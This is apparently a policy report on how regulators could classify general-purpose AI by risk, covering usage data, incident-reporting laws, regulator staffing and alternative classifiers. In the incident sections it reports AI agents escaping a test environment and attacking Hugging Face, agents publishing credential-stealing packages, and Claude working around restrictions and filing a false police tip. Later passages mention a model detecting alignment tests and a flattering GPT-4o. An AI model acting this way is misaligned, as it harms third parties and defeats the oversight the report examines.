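Ren and colleagues found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some reports because they searched by device and maker names, and manufacturers can also find faults on their own. Still, a regulator relying on these reports would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices. A few reports can be enough to prompt a recall. In a study of Class I recalls of heart devices, companies had received between six and 54 complaints before each recall, according to Healio (2024). Each complaint required someone to notice that the device might be at fault.

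### What people use chatbots for

A regulator watching general-purpose models in this way would first need to know what people do with them. OpenAI uses a language model to sort one million ChatGPT messages a month by topic and purpose. Rijo (2026) reviews the latest data in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and questions about health and fitness, rose from 26.1% to 28.1% and overtook writing as the largest category. Almost all of these changes happened after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

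The largest independent study is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 65,689 American adults shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A language model gave each of the 3.4 million conversations a main subject from a list of 28. Health was the most common, at 10.2%. A classifier that counted any conversation about health, including emotional support, put the share at 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of those, or about 4% of all conversations.

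For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete chat histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. The proportion of conversations in which people mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections grew from a few percent to about a fifth. One of the researchers read 400 of these and found that nearly all also contained a request. One person, for example, listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. The participants were online gig workers, so the figures don't describe whole countries.

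Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude are lower, partly because it counted only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found about 38,000 of these among 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* notes that 27% of these conversations concerned health and wellness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional.

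| What researchers counted | Health | Emotional or expressive use | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages worldwide (OpenAI) | Over 5% | Just under 2% in 2025 | 32% |
| ChatGPT conversations of US adults (Rutgers University) | 10% as main subject, 22% by the broader count | About 4% | About 11% at the mid-morning peak |
| ChatGPT conversations in four countries (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | 10% in India, 17% in Brazil | About 20% | 21% |
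| Claude conversations (Anthropic) | Just under 2%, personal advice only | 2.9% | Not comparable |

These results differ by a factor of ten, mostly because the researchers counted different things. In OpenAI's own data, just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health, but about a quarter of weekly users ask about it, according to EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. The number of people exposed is usually the better measure for assigning a risk level.

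In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, 29% of American adults said they used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, ABC News reports in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that they use it to understand lab results and also for diagnosis, although OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis.

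### The common uses are not the listed ones

Few of these uses appear in Annex III, the EU's high-risk list. The list covers AI used to rank job applicants or grade students, but not AI used to help applicants with their CVs (a common request in the four-country study), tutor students, give health advice or provide companionship.

The best data also omit the people a regulator would most want included. The OpenAI and Rutgers University data sets cover only adults, so lonely teenagers appear in neither. OpenAI also excludes company accounts. In *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), it published figures on 165 kinds of work activity, but it took the categories from a US government database of occupations, so a regulator would have to match them to Annex III.

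The companies hold the conversations and publish only summaries, which outside researchers cannot re-analyse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that fixed categories are better at recognising the uses their designers expected. "Practical guidance", for example, can include both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. They therefore also used software to group similar conversations without preset categories. This revealed uses that OpenAI's categories had hidden, such as advice on earning money online in India and Pakistan.

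A regulator looking for unforeseen uses would need a method like this one, which analyzes conversations rather than published totals. Paz wants regulators to map how AI contributes to decisions and to simulate a rule's effects before adopting it, which would require much of the same information. Access to conversations would raise a serious privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things they might not tell a doctor. Rutgers University avoids part of this problem by relying on volunteers and publishing only totals, and a regulator could commission similar panels.

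### Four duties to report harm

Regulators currently learn about problems mainly from reports of harm. The table compares four reporting duties. The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Mainly manufacturers; health professionals may do so voluntarily | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Generally 30 days for manufacturers |
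| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The FDA's system is the only one of the four with a long record, and its problem codes cover uses the manufacturer did not expect. But it applies only to medical devices, so the maker of a general chatbot has no duty to report when a patient relies on a wrong answer.

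The AI Act's duty depends on the words "serious incident". Legislators defined the term for AI systems, such as hiring software, and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
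- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Harm to property was the only kind of reportable harm that plausibly applied. EU law seems to understand that as damage to physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

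The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI has signed both avoid this result by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither binds companies or courts. The Act also generally applies only to models on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage was internal. OpenAI reported the incident anyway, but it did not report one from May 2026, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords or other credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

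LawAI argues that authorities should interpret the reporting duty by its purpose, which is to tell the AI Office about systemic risks. The duty would then cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on it, and some near misses. The argument is sound, because a regulator can't supervise a risk it hasn't heard of. But a company facing a fine can reasonably object that it followed the definition in the law, so an amendment would be safer than guidance. LawAI also suggests protecting companies that report from sanctions, as aviation authorities do. This would encourage reports, but it would make it harder to punish companies for preventable failures.

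California sets a clearer reporting deadline but defines reportable incidents more narrowly. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Another category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI also criticises the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations, pointing out that public data do not show whether OpenAI used that many to train the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI used fewer, the law would not cover that model.

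These rules would catch few of the harms from everyday use. A patient's death after false reassurance, or serious harm to a teenager, could count as a serious incident under the AI Act, but OpenAI would have to learn of the harm and connect it to the chat. An unfair ranking of applicants might breach fundamental rights, but a single ranking rarely proves discrimination. California's law would cover none of these cases, because they fall outside its categories or far below its thresholds.

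None of the four duties requires a company to report a new use, or a sharp rise in an old one, before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI already produces monthly figures, so a duty to report large changes in sensitive uses would add little work. Such a duty would work better if an outside body chose the categories.

### Two months to notice a false tip

Even a developer testing its own model can take a long time to notice a problem. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

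In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

Anthropic was about as well placed to notice the tip as a developer can be, since it ran the model and could record the model's actions. A shorter legal deadline would not have helped much, because California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours start only when the developer learns of an incident. The tip would probably not have counted as an incident under California's law anyway, since it injured nobody.

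LawAI recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking. This requirement would address the Philadelphia delay more directly than a shorter reporting deadline. It would help less with ordinary chatbot use, where the log ends with the model's answer and any harm happens later.

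## Do regulators have the staff, expertise and access to classify general-purpose models?

Incident reports and conversation records help a regulator only if its staff can interpret them and have time to act on them. The FDA and the EU's AI Office have capable staff, but too few to keep reassessing products that change every few weeks. The FDA has also recently lost many of its staff.

### The FDA after the cuts

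The FDA's device centre had 2,260 employees in 2024. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed staff there in two rounds, and many others retired or left. According to MedTech Dive, ProPublica reported that August that the centre had lost about 22% of its workforce, which would leave roughly 1,760 people. Submissions from companies rose from 20,727 in 2024 to 21,780 in 2025, so the load grew from about nine submissions per employee to about 12.

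Submissions vary greatly in size. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a fact sheet on the fees that companies pay, counts 4,151 510(k) notifications, 69 De Novo requests and 581 premarket approval applications and supplements in the 2025 fiscal year. These make up less than a quarter of all submissions that year. The rest include questions that companies ask before applying and notices of changes in manufacturing.

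The centre's current size is not public. It left the staff total out of its 2025 report, and the health department did not give MedTech Dive a figure despite several requests. The FDA lost more than 4,400 people, about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026. It has since started hiring again, and device officials said in October 2026 that they were focused on restaffing (RAPS, *Tarver*). The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Sean Boyd, who used to run one of the centre's offices, told MedTech Dive that new reviewers take two to three years to train, so someone who joined in November 2026 would be fully trained in late 2028 at the earliest.

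The cuts also reached the staff a regulator would most need for AI. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* describes losses in the AI and digital health teams, including researchers who helped evaluate imaging devices. A week later the FDA was trying to rehire about 300 people across the agency, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*, but it was unclear how many would return. MedTech Dive reports that a draft fee agreement would make the device centre publish staff numbers for each office twice a year, which could eventually show how many people work on digital health.

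### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

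Two units do most of the enforcement, one for compliance with the AI Act and one for the risks of the most advanced models. Together they have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, implies that 38 more people are about to start, but these are probably the same posts.

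If the Commission fills all the posts, the two units will have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In August 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, so it has about two enforcement staff per provider. The same staff must now also check how companies such as OpenAI classify the chatbots they build on their own models.

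The office has hired some respected specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions recruits from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. However, the safety unit had no head from June 2024, when the Commission set up the office, until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty a year after applications closed in December 2024. The Commission had appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate to it by the time enforcement began. By then, the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose alerts can lead the Commission to put a model in the stricter category, had only just held its first meeting.

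Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they are well placed to judge whether a model could help someone hack a power company. Judging whether a chatbot harms lonely teenagers or ranks job applicants unfairly requires other knowledge, such as child psychology and employment law. By contrast, the FDA has plenty of people who know about kidney disease, but general chatbots also give legal advice and mark essays.

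National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the rules for the high-risk list. They check systems already on the market, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Many governments have been slow to set up this enforcement. Each member state had to name a single contact point by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A country without a contact point may still have inspectors, and there appears to be no EU-wide count of them. These authorities would have to deal with a small firm that became a provider by ranking sixty CVs, and there are far more such firms than companies that train models.

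### What falls behind

The FDA has kept up with its reviews despite the cuts. The device centre authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, compared with 120 in 2024, and says it is on track to meet its main targets for review times. But its policy work shrank. It issued 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38 the year before. The administration's general preference for fewer rules probably explains part of the drop. Still, the FDA has used guidance to tell software companies which products count as devices, so less guidance means more uncertainty for makers of new kinds of software.

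Lawyers and consultants who represent device companies also complain that the FDA's advice has become less consistent. In one case, the agency advised a company on how to analyse an AI product's performance and changed its expectations a year later. In others, new staff took over a review halfway through and were more cautious than their predecessors. These lawyers and consultants may be biased towards their clients, but one would expect such problems at an agency that has lost many experienced reviewers.

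The European Commission missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on the high-risk category, which companies need in order to classify their own systems. It published a draft in May, then extended the consultation by four weeks to 23 July because companies and other groups asked for more time. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the target for the final text is the end of 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

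Technical standards are further behind. A company that follows the EU's official ("harmonised") standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the bodies were still working on the others, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

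The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points providers to the voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not bring the same legal presumption as following standards would. More staff at the Commission would have done little to speed up the standards, because outside committees write them. Turning expert judgement into written tests is slow, and it is harder when the product has no fixed purpose.

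### Regulators and developers work at different speeds

The table compares how long regulators took over some of their decisions with how fast AI has been changing.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| The FDA gives a final class to the last 26 device types from 1976 (2009–2019) | 10 years |
| European standards bodies publish a first AI Act standard after the Commission's request | 3 years and 5 months |
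| The FDA moves surgical staplers to a higher class, from proposal to final order | About 2 years and 6 months |
| The FDA moves medical image analyzers to a lower class, from proposal to final order | 19 months |
| The EU bans AI systems for sexual deepfakes, after most governments saw no need for new bans | Up to 14 months |
| The length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles | 3.6 months |
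| The FDA clears UpDoc, a single app with a narrow purpose | 85 days |
| Google releases four models | 7 weeks |

The testing company Artificial Analysis reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google is releasing models at an increasing pace. A regulator does not have to reconsider a risk level after each release. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use whichever model does it, and most new versions of a chatbot do the old tasks a little better, so a fixed list of uses still works quite well when models change in this way.

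It works badly when a new model makes a new use practical. The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, based on how long a skilled person would take. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The change took 20 months, about as long as the FDA needed for the image analyzers.

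METR also found that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. To test a model with a horizon of 27 hours, evaluators need tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days. If a regulator had one person do each of a hundred such tasks for comparison, the work would take 2,700 hours, or about a year and a half full-time, and by then developers would have released several new models. METR adds that models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with people no longer reveals much about the differences between strong models.

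Automatic triggers and predetermined change control plans would save regulators time, but someone would still have to keep the tests hard enough to be informative.

### What regulators can see inside the companies

The AI Office has strong legal powers to get information about models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also interview a company's employees during an investigation, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Before August, it depended on companies' cooperation.

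To use these powers well, the office has to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to 高. The Act also generally exempts tests before release, the *New York Times* reported, which made it unclear how far the office could act on the break-in (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

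The Commission may have a better view of everyday use through the Digital Services Act, under which it has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. That law covers risks from a service's design and use, including risks to minors. Uuk reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the team enforcing it and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. This would be a sensible way to cover the lonely teenager, whose evening conversations fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list.

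The FDA can't demand information about a general chatbot unless it treats the chatbot as a medical device. Its powers over AI devices already on sale may also be too weak. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it has enough power to monitor those devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

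Outside evaluators now have closer access to some companies than most regulators do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

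In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

A regulator that wanted six people at each of ten leading developers would need 60, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot choose them or negotiate what they may look at. An embedded evaluator can warn the public but cannot change a model's risk level or order a company to do anything. The evaluators also specialise in how models behave and what they can do. Unless their scope includes customers' conversations, they won't find out that recruiters have started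 pasting in CVs.

Even full access to a model before release doesn't fully show how it will behave afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that, in the institute's test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users.

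### Hiring, borrowing and charging

One reply is that governments can fix a shortage of staff by hiring more people, borrowing experts they can't afford to employ and charging the industry for the cost. The AI Office grew from about 125 people in 2025 to more than 140 in 2026, and its 60 panel members work elsewhere. The FDA has relied on outside panels for half a century.

The FDA also shows that fees can pay for a large expert staff. Device companies have paid them since Congress passed a law in 2002. The FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report* shows that the agency collected $420 million in fiscal year 2025 and spent $410 million in fees on device review. It also spent $272 million of public money, since the law allows it to use the fees only if public spending stays above a minimum. Together, the fees and public money paid for the equivalent of 2,048 full-time staff, at about $333,000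 each including operating costs.

At that rate, the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would cost about $53 million a year, or about $1.8 million per provider if 30 providers split it equally. That would be a negligible expense for the largest developers but a heavy one for a start-up, so a fee would have to rise with revenue. The FDA similarly charges small businesses less.

The FDA charges for classification. For the 2027 fiscal year, its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists fees of $636,732 for premarket approval, $191,020 for a De Novo request and $28,653 for a 510(k) notification. For $8,596, a company can ask the FDA which class its device is in or which requirements apply to it. A chatbot maker could use this procedure, but a company that benefits from uncertainty about how its product is regulated has no reason to pay for an answer.

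Fee funding is also less secure than it looks. The dismissals of February 2025 included staff whose work the fees supported. The current fee agreement sets hiring targets and lowers fees if they are missed, but the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 replaces these with public reporting. The draft agreement would bring in about $580 million a year, according to MedTech Dive. Mark Leahey, who heads a device makers' association, said net hiring for device reviews had fallen in recent years, even though the industry had hoped for more reviewers.

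The FDA negotiates its fees with the industry, so the agreement also reflects what companies want, which is mainly quick and predictable reviews. The agreement's review goals cover applications, and the FDA's summary mentions none for reclassification. At a public meeting on the draft in August 2026, patient groups asked for more attention to safety after devices go on sale. An agency funded this way could clear new products on time for years without re-examining old classifications.

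A fee for general-purpose models would work better if providers paid it every year, whether or not they applied for anything. The FDA already charges most registered device establishments $13,785 a year. An annual fee could pay people to study how the use of a chatbot changes, which no application would prompt them to do. Legislators could also write that task into the agency's goals so that it, too, would have a deadline.

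## Who else could assign risk levels?

Even with more staff, a regulator would see far less of what people do with a chatbot than its developer does. But an administrative board doesn't have to assign every risk level itself. Legislatures, developers, outside auditors, employers and courts already make some of the decisions that determine how strictly the law treats a general-purpose model, and each makes some of them better than a board could.

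### Seven candidates

The table rates seven candidates on five qualities, with a reason for each rating. Knowledge covers how the model behaves and what people use it for. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system professionally, such as the recruiter's employer.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legal authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low: members usually hear of a harm once it is public | Medium: companies lobby, and governments protect their own start-ups | Low: laws usually take years, though the EU banned one kind of system within 14 months | High: it can create levels and duties | High: voters can remove members |
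| Central AI agency | Medium: it can demand access to models but lacks experts on every use | Fairly high: it has no product to sell, but depends on companies for information | Medium: it needs no new law for each decision, but has few staff | Medium: it has only the powers a legislature grants | Fairly high: courts and legislators can review its decisions |
| Sector regulators | High on harm in their own field, low on models | Fairly high: same reasons as a central agency | Low: the FDA took 19 months to lower the class of image analyzers | Medium: their powers stop at the edge of the field | Fairly high: same reasons as a central agency |
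| Developers | High: they hold the models and the conversation records | Low: a stricter level costs them money | High: OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o within days | Low: they can bind only themselves and their customers | Low: they can rewrite their own rules |
| Outside auditors | Medium: it depends on the access that companies give | Medium: the company usually chooses and pays them | Medium: a yearly audit misses many releases | Low: they can report but not order | Low: they answer mainly to their client |
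| Deployers | High on their own use, low on the model | Low: they want to keep using the tool | High: an employer can stop a use the same day | Low: it covers only their own staff | Medium: people they harm can sue, if they find out |
| Courts | Medium: they study one case closely | High: judges have no stake in the outcome | Low: they act after the harm | High, but only over the case before them | Medium: they publish reasons, and higher courts can overturn them |

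Few candidates have both the knowledge and the independence to assign risk levels. The developer has the records but also a reason to prefer a low level, while the judge has neither. The main proposals differ in whether they leave the assessor with limited knowledge or limited independence, and in how they try to make up for it.

### A single agency

An early proposal came from the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who suggested in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that one federal agency could sort algorithms into five types. Type 0 follows fixed instructions. Type 1 has some randomness, but people can easily predict and explain it. Type 2 is a "black box" that is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Type 3 can pass a Turing test, in which a person tries to tell from a conversation whether they are talking to a machine. Type 4 can improve itself. Most algorithms would fall into the lower types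 and escape federal scrutiny. Today's chatbots are at least Type 2 whatever people use them for, so a chatbot would get the same type for an email draft as for a lab result.

The agency could also set performance standards for particular uses, which would distinguish the email from the job applications. Tutt's example for hiring software is that, with 95% confidence, the applicants it favours must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. An inspector could apply this to software that screens thousands of people, but not to a recruiter using a chatbot to sort sixty applications. Suppose the chatbot's top ten contains six of the 30 men and four of the 30 women. The women's success rate is a third lower than the men's, but picking ten names at random would give a split at least that uneven, in one direction or the other, nearly three times in four.

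Tutt would require the most dangerous algorithms to get approval before release, sometimes with conditions. The agency might approve a cruise control program for highways only, and it could punish off-label use. That makes sense for a carmaker but less sense for a patient who asks a general chatbot about a blood test, because the patient would be the off-label user.

Tutt preferred a central agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane. If each sector's regulator made its own rules, the algorithm could be held to different standards in each sector, and lessons from one would not readily reach the others. If each state made its own rules, companies would face a patchwork, which California, New York and Illinois have since begun to create. His argument is stronger for assessing models than for assessing their uses. One team could measure how often a model invents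 facts and share the result with every agency, but judging the harm from a wrong answer about a kidney test takes doctors, wherever they work.

Later proposals concentrate on the most advanced models. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wanted a central regulator to sort models into tiers by indicators of capability, with more duties for higher tiers. Companies such as Nvidia and IBM instead wanted existing regulators to each oversee AI in their own industry. The Center argued that this worked while developers built AI for narrow tasks, but that people can misuse a general model in many fields at once, and that such models improve very fast and may evade control. The EU's category for models with systemic risk works much like the Center's tiers and has the same limits.

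In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which would require testing and auditing and could block or reverse a release. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours approval before release, but recommends a good deal of groundwork before any agency applies it to frontier models.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that a simple copy of drug approval would fit, because the product to be approved is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain to estimate, and several companies share the work of building and releasing a system. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the approach could lead to "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture the regulator. The heart pump case supports the concern about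 defining the product, since a loose description let a new use through.

### Rules for the activity, whatever the tool

A legislature can avoid classifying the technology by regulating what people do with it. Andrew Selbst, Solon Barocas and their coauthors defend this approach in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). A "tech-neutral" rule governs an activity and its consequences, while a "tech-specific" rule governs a particular technical method. A ban on discrimination in hiring is tech-neutral because it applies whether recruiters use a chatbot, a spreadsheet or their own judgment.

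Developers of single-purpose AI could comply with such rules fairly easily, since they knew which activity they were building for. Compliance is harder with general-purpose AI because, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the paper, it adapts, has no specific task, raises new legal concerns and passes through a complicated chain of companies. These difficulties have led to calls to regulate the model itself, an approach Selbst and Barocas's group calls shallow because it relies on proxies such as the number of parameters.

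They also worry that companies will switch to a method the rule does not mention and produce the same result. They cite EU law on genetically modified organisms, which encouraged what the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations", products that comply with the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is open to the same objection, since a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations.

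Tech-neutral rules work well for unforeseen tools but less well for unforeseen activities. Discrimination law applied to the recruiter's chatbot from the day it was released, without anyone having to predict it. But no long-standing body of law governs a teenager's nightly conversations with a machine, so there is no neutral rule to apply. Even when a rule exists, as with unfair hiring, someone still has to notice the violation.

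*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) would put the legal duties on the company that builds the application. A language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and designing the model well cannot guarantee that any of these uses will work fairly. Engler, then at Brookings, wanted any developer selling a model for hiring, medicine, education or finance to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test it without limit, attack it, remove parts of it and take full responsibility for the result. Regulators would deal with one company for each application.

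This would help the maker of a hiring product, who today often can reach the underlying model only through the developer's online service and pays for every test. Engler admits that it wouldn't reduce misuse and would probably make it slightly worse, because more copies of the model would circulate. His proposal also assumes that some company stands between the developer and the user. But since ChatGPT's release, twenty days after he published the proposal, the recruiter has been able to paste sixty applications straight into the developer's own product.

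Another option is to give each situation its own level. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the 2023 draft of the AI Act for sorting systems by broad field of use. They borrowed a method from climate science that assesses a risk by the hazard, who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how people respond. The same chatbot could then be minimal-risk in one scenario and high-risk in another. For the lab result, the hazard is a wrong explanation, and a patient alone is much more vulnerable to it than a doctor. This fits the four uses better than a single level does, but somebody still has to write the scenarios, and nobody will have written one for an unforeseen use.

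### Plans that companies write and others check

Coglianese and Crum note that no rule can list every use, and after considering the alternatives, they conclude that the companies should do most of the work under supervision. Performance standards suit a fixed task, such as a chatbot taking restaurant orders, but no longer cover the risk if customers start asking the chatbot about life-threatening allergies. Disclosure depends on readers understanding it, and developers' published documents about their models are often too technical for ordinary customers. A company can also do well on the disclosed tests without reducing the real problems.

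They recommend what they call management-based regulation. The law obliges each developer to:

1. study the range of uses and harms that its model might have
2. write a plan for managing them, including testing and auditing
3. carry out the plan and give users a way to report problems
4. revise the plan as new uses and failures appear

Government inspectors or independent auditors check the plan and whether the company follows it, and can carry out an emergency audit if they learn of a dangerous defect. The regulator doesn't need detailed knowledge of every model, and the rules don't go out of date with each release.

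The approach gives the first step to the company, which has the knowledge. But it also lets the company decide which uses matter, and a company may overlook a use for commercial reasons. The EU's self-classification has the same weakness, including the scope for risk hacking. Coglianese and Crum recognise part of the problem, writing that companies need the right incentives and that private efforts may slacken if regulators stop paying attention. An inspector who has only the company's plan can check whether the company followed it, but would struggle to find a use the plan left out. The inspector therefore also needs information about use from a source the company doesn't control.

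### The levels that developers set themselves

The largest developers already assign risk levels to their own models. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Both base the level on a model's dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards at higher levels.

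In the version of Anthropic's policy in force in spring 2025, one trigger for Level 3 safeguards was a model's ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development.

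Three changes from 2025 are well documented:

- **April:** OpenAI rewrote its framework. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels of the first version and stopped treating persuasion as a category that could raise a model's level.
- **May:** Anthropic applied Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, the first model to get them. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.
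- **July:** OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can act on websites, as "High" in biology, also without definite evidence.

The companies' decisions in May and July compare well with the FDA's record. When evidence about a medical device is poor, the device usually stays in its existing class. The companies responded to poor evidence by assigning a higher risk level, and they did so as part of the release instead of years later.

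The April change points the other way. OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category, so it can no longer raise a model's risk level, though OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies. In the same month, it released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The new framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A public agency that relaxed its rules because another country had done so would at least have to justify the decision to a legislature.

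Frequent revision is not a fault in itself. Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that a practice companies develop while releasing products will often be poorly explained at first and need correcting. It suggests judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually answer them. That is a fair test of how serious a company is, but counting revisions doesn't show whether they made thresholds stricter or looser.

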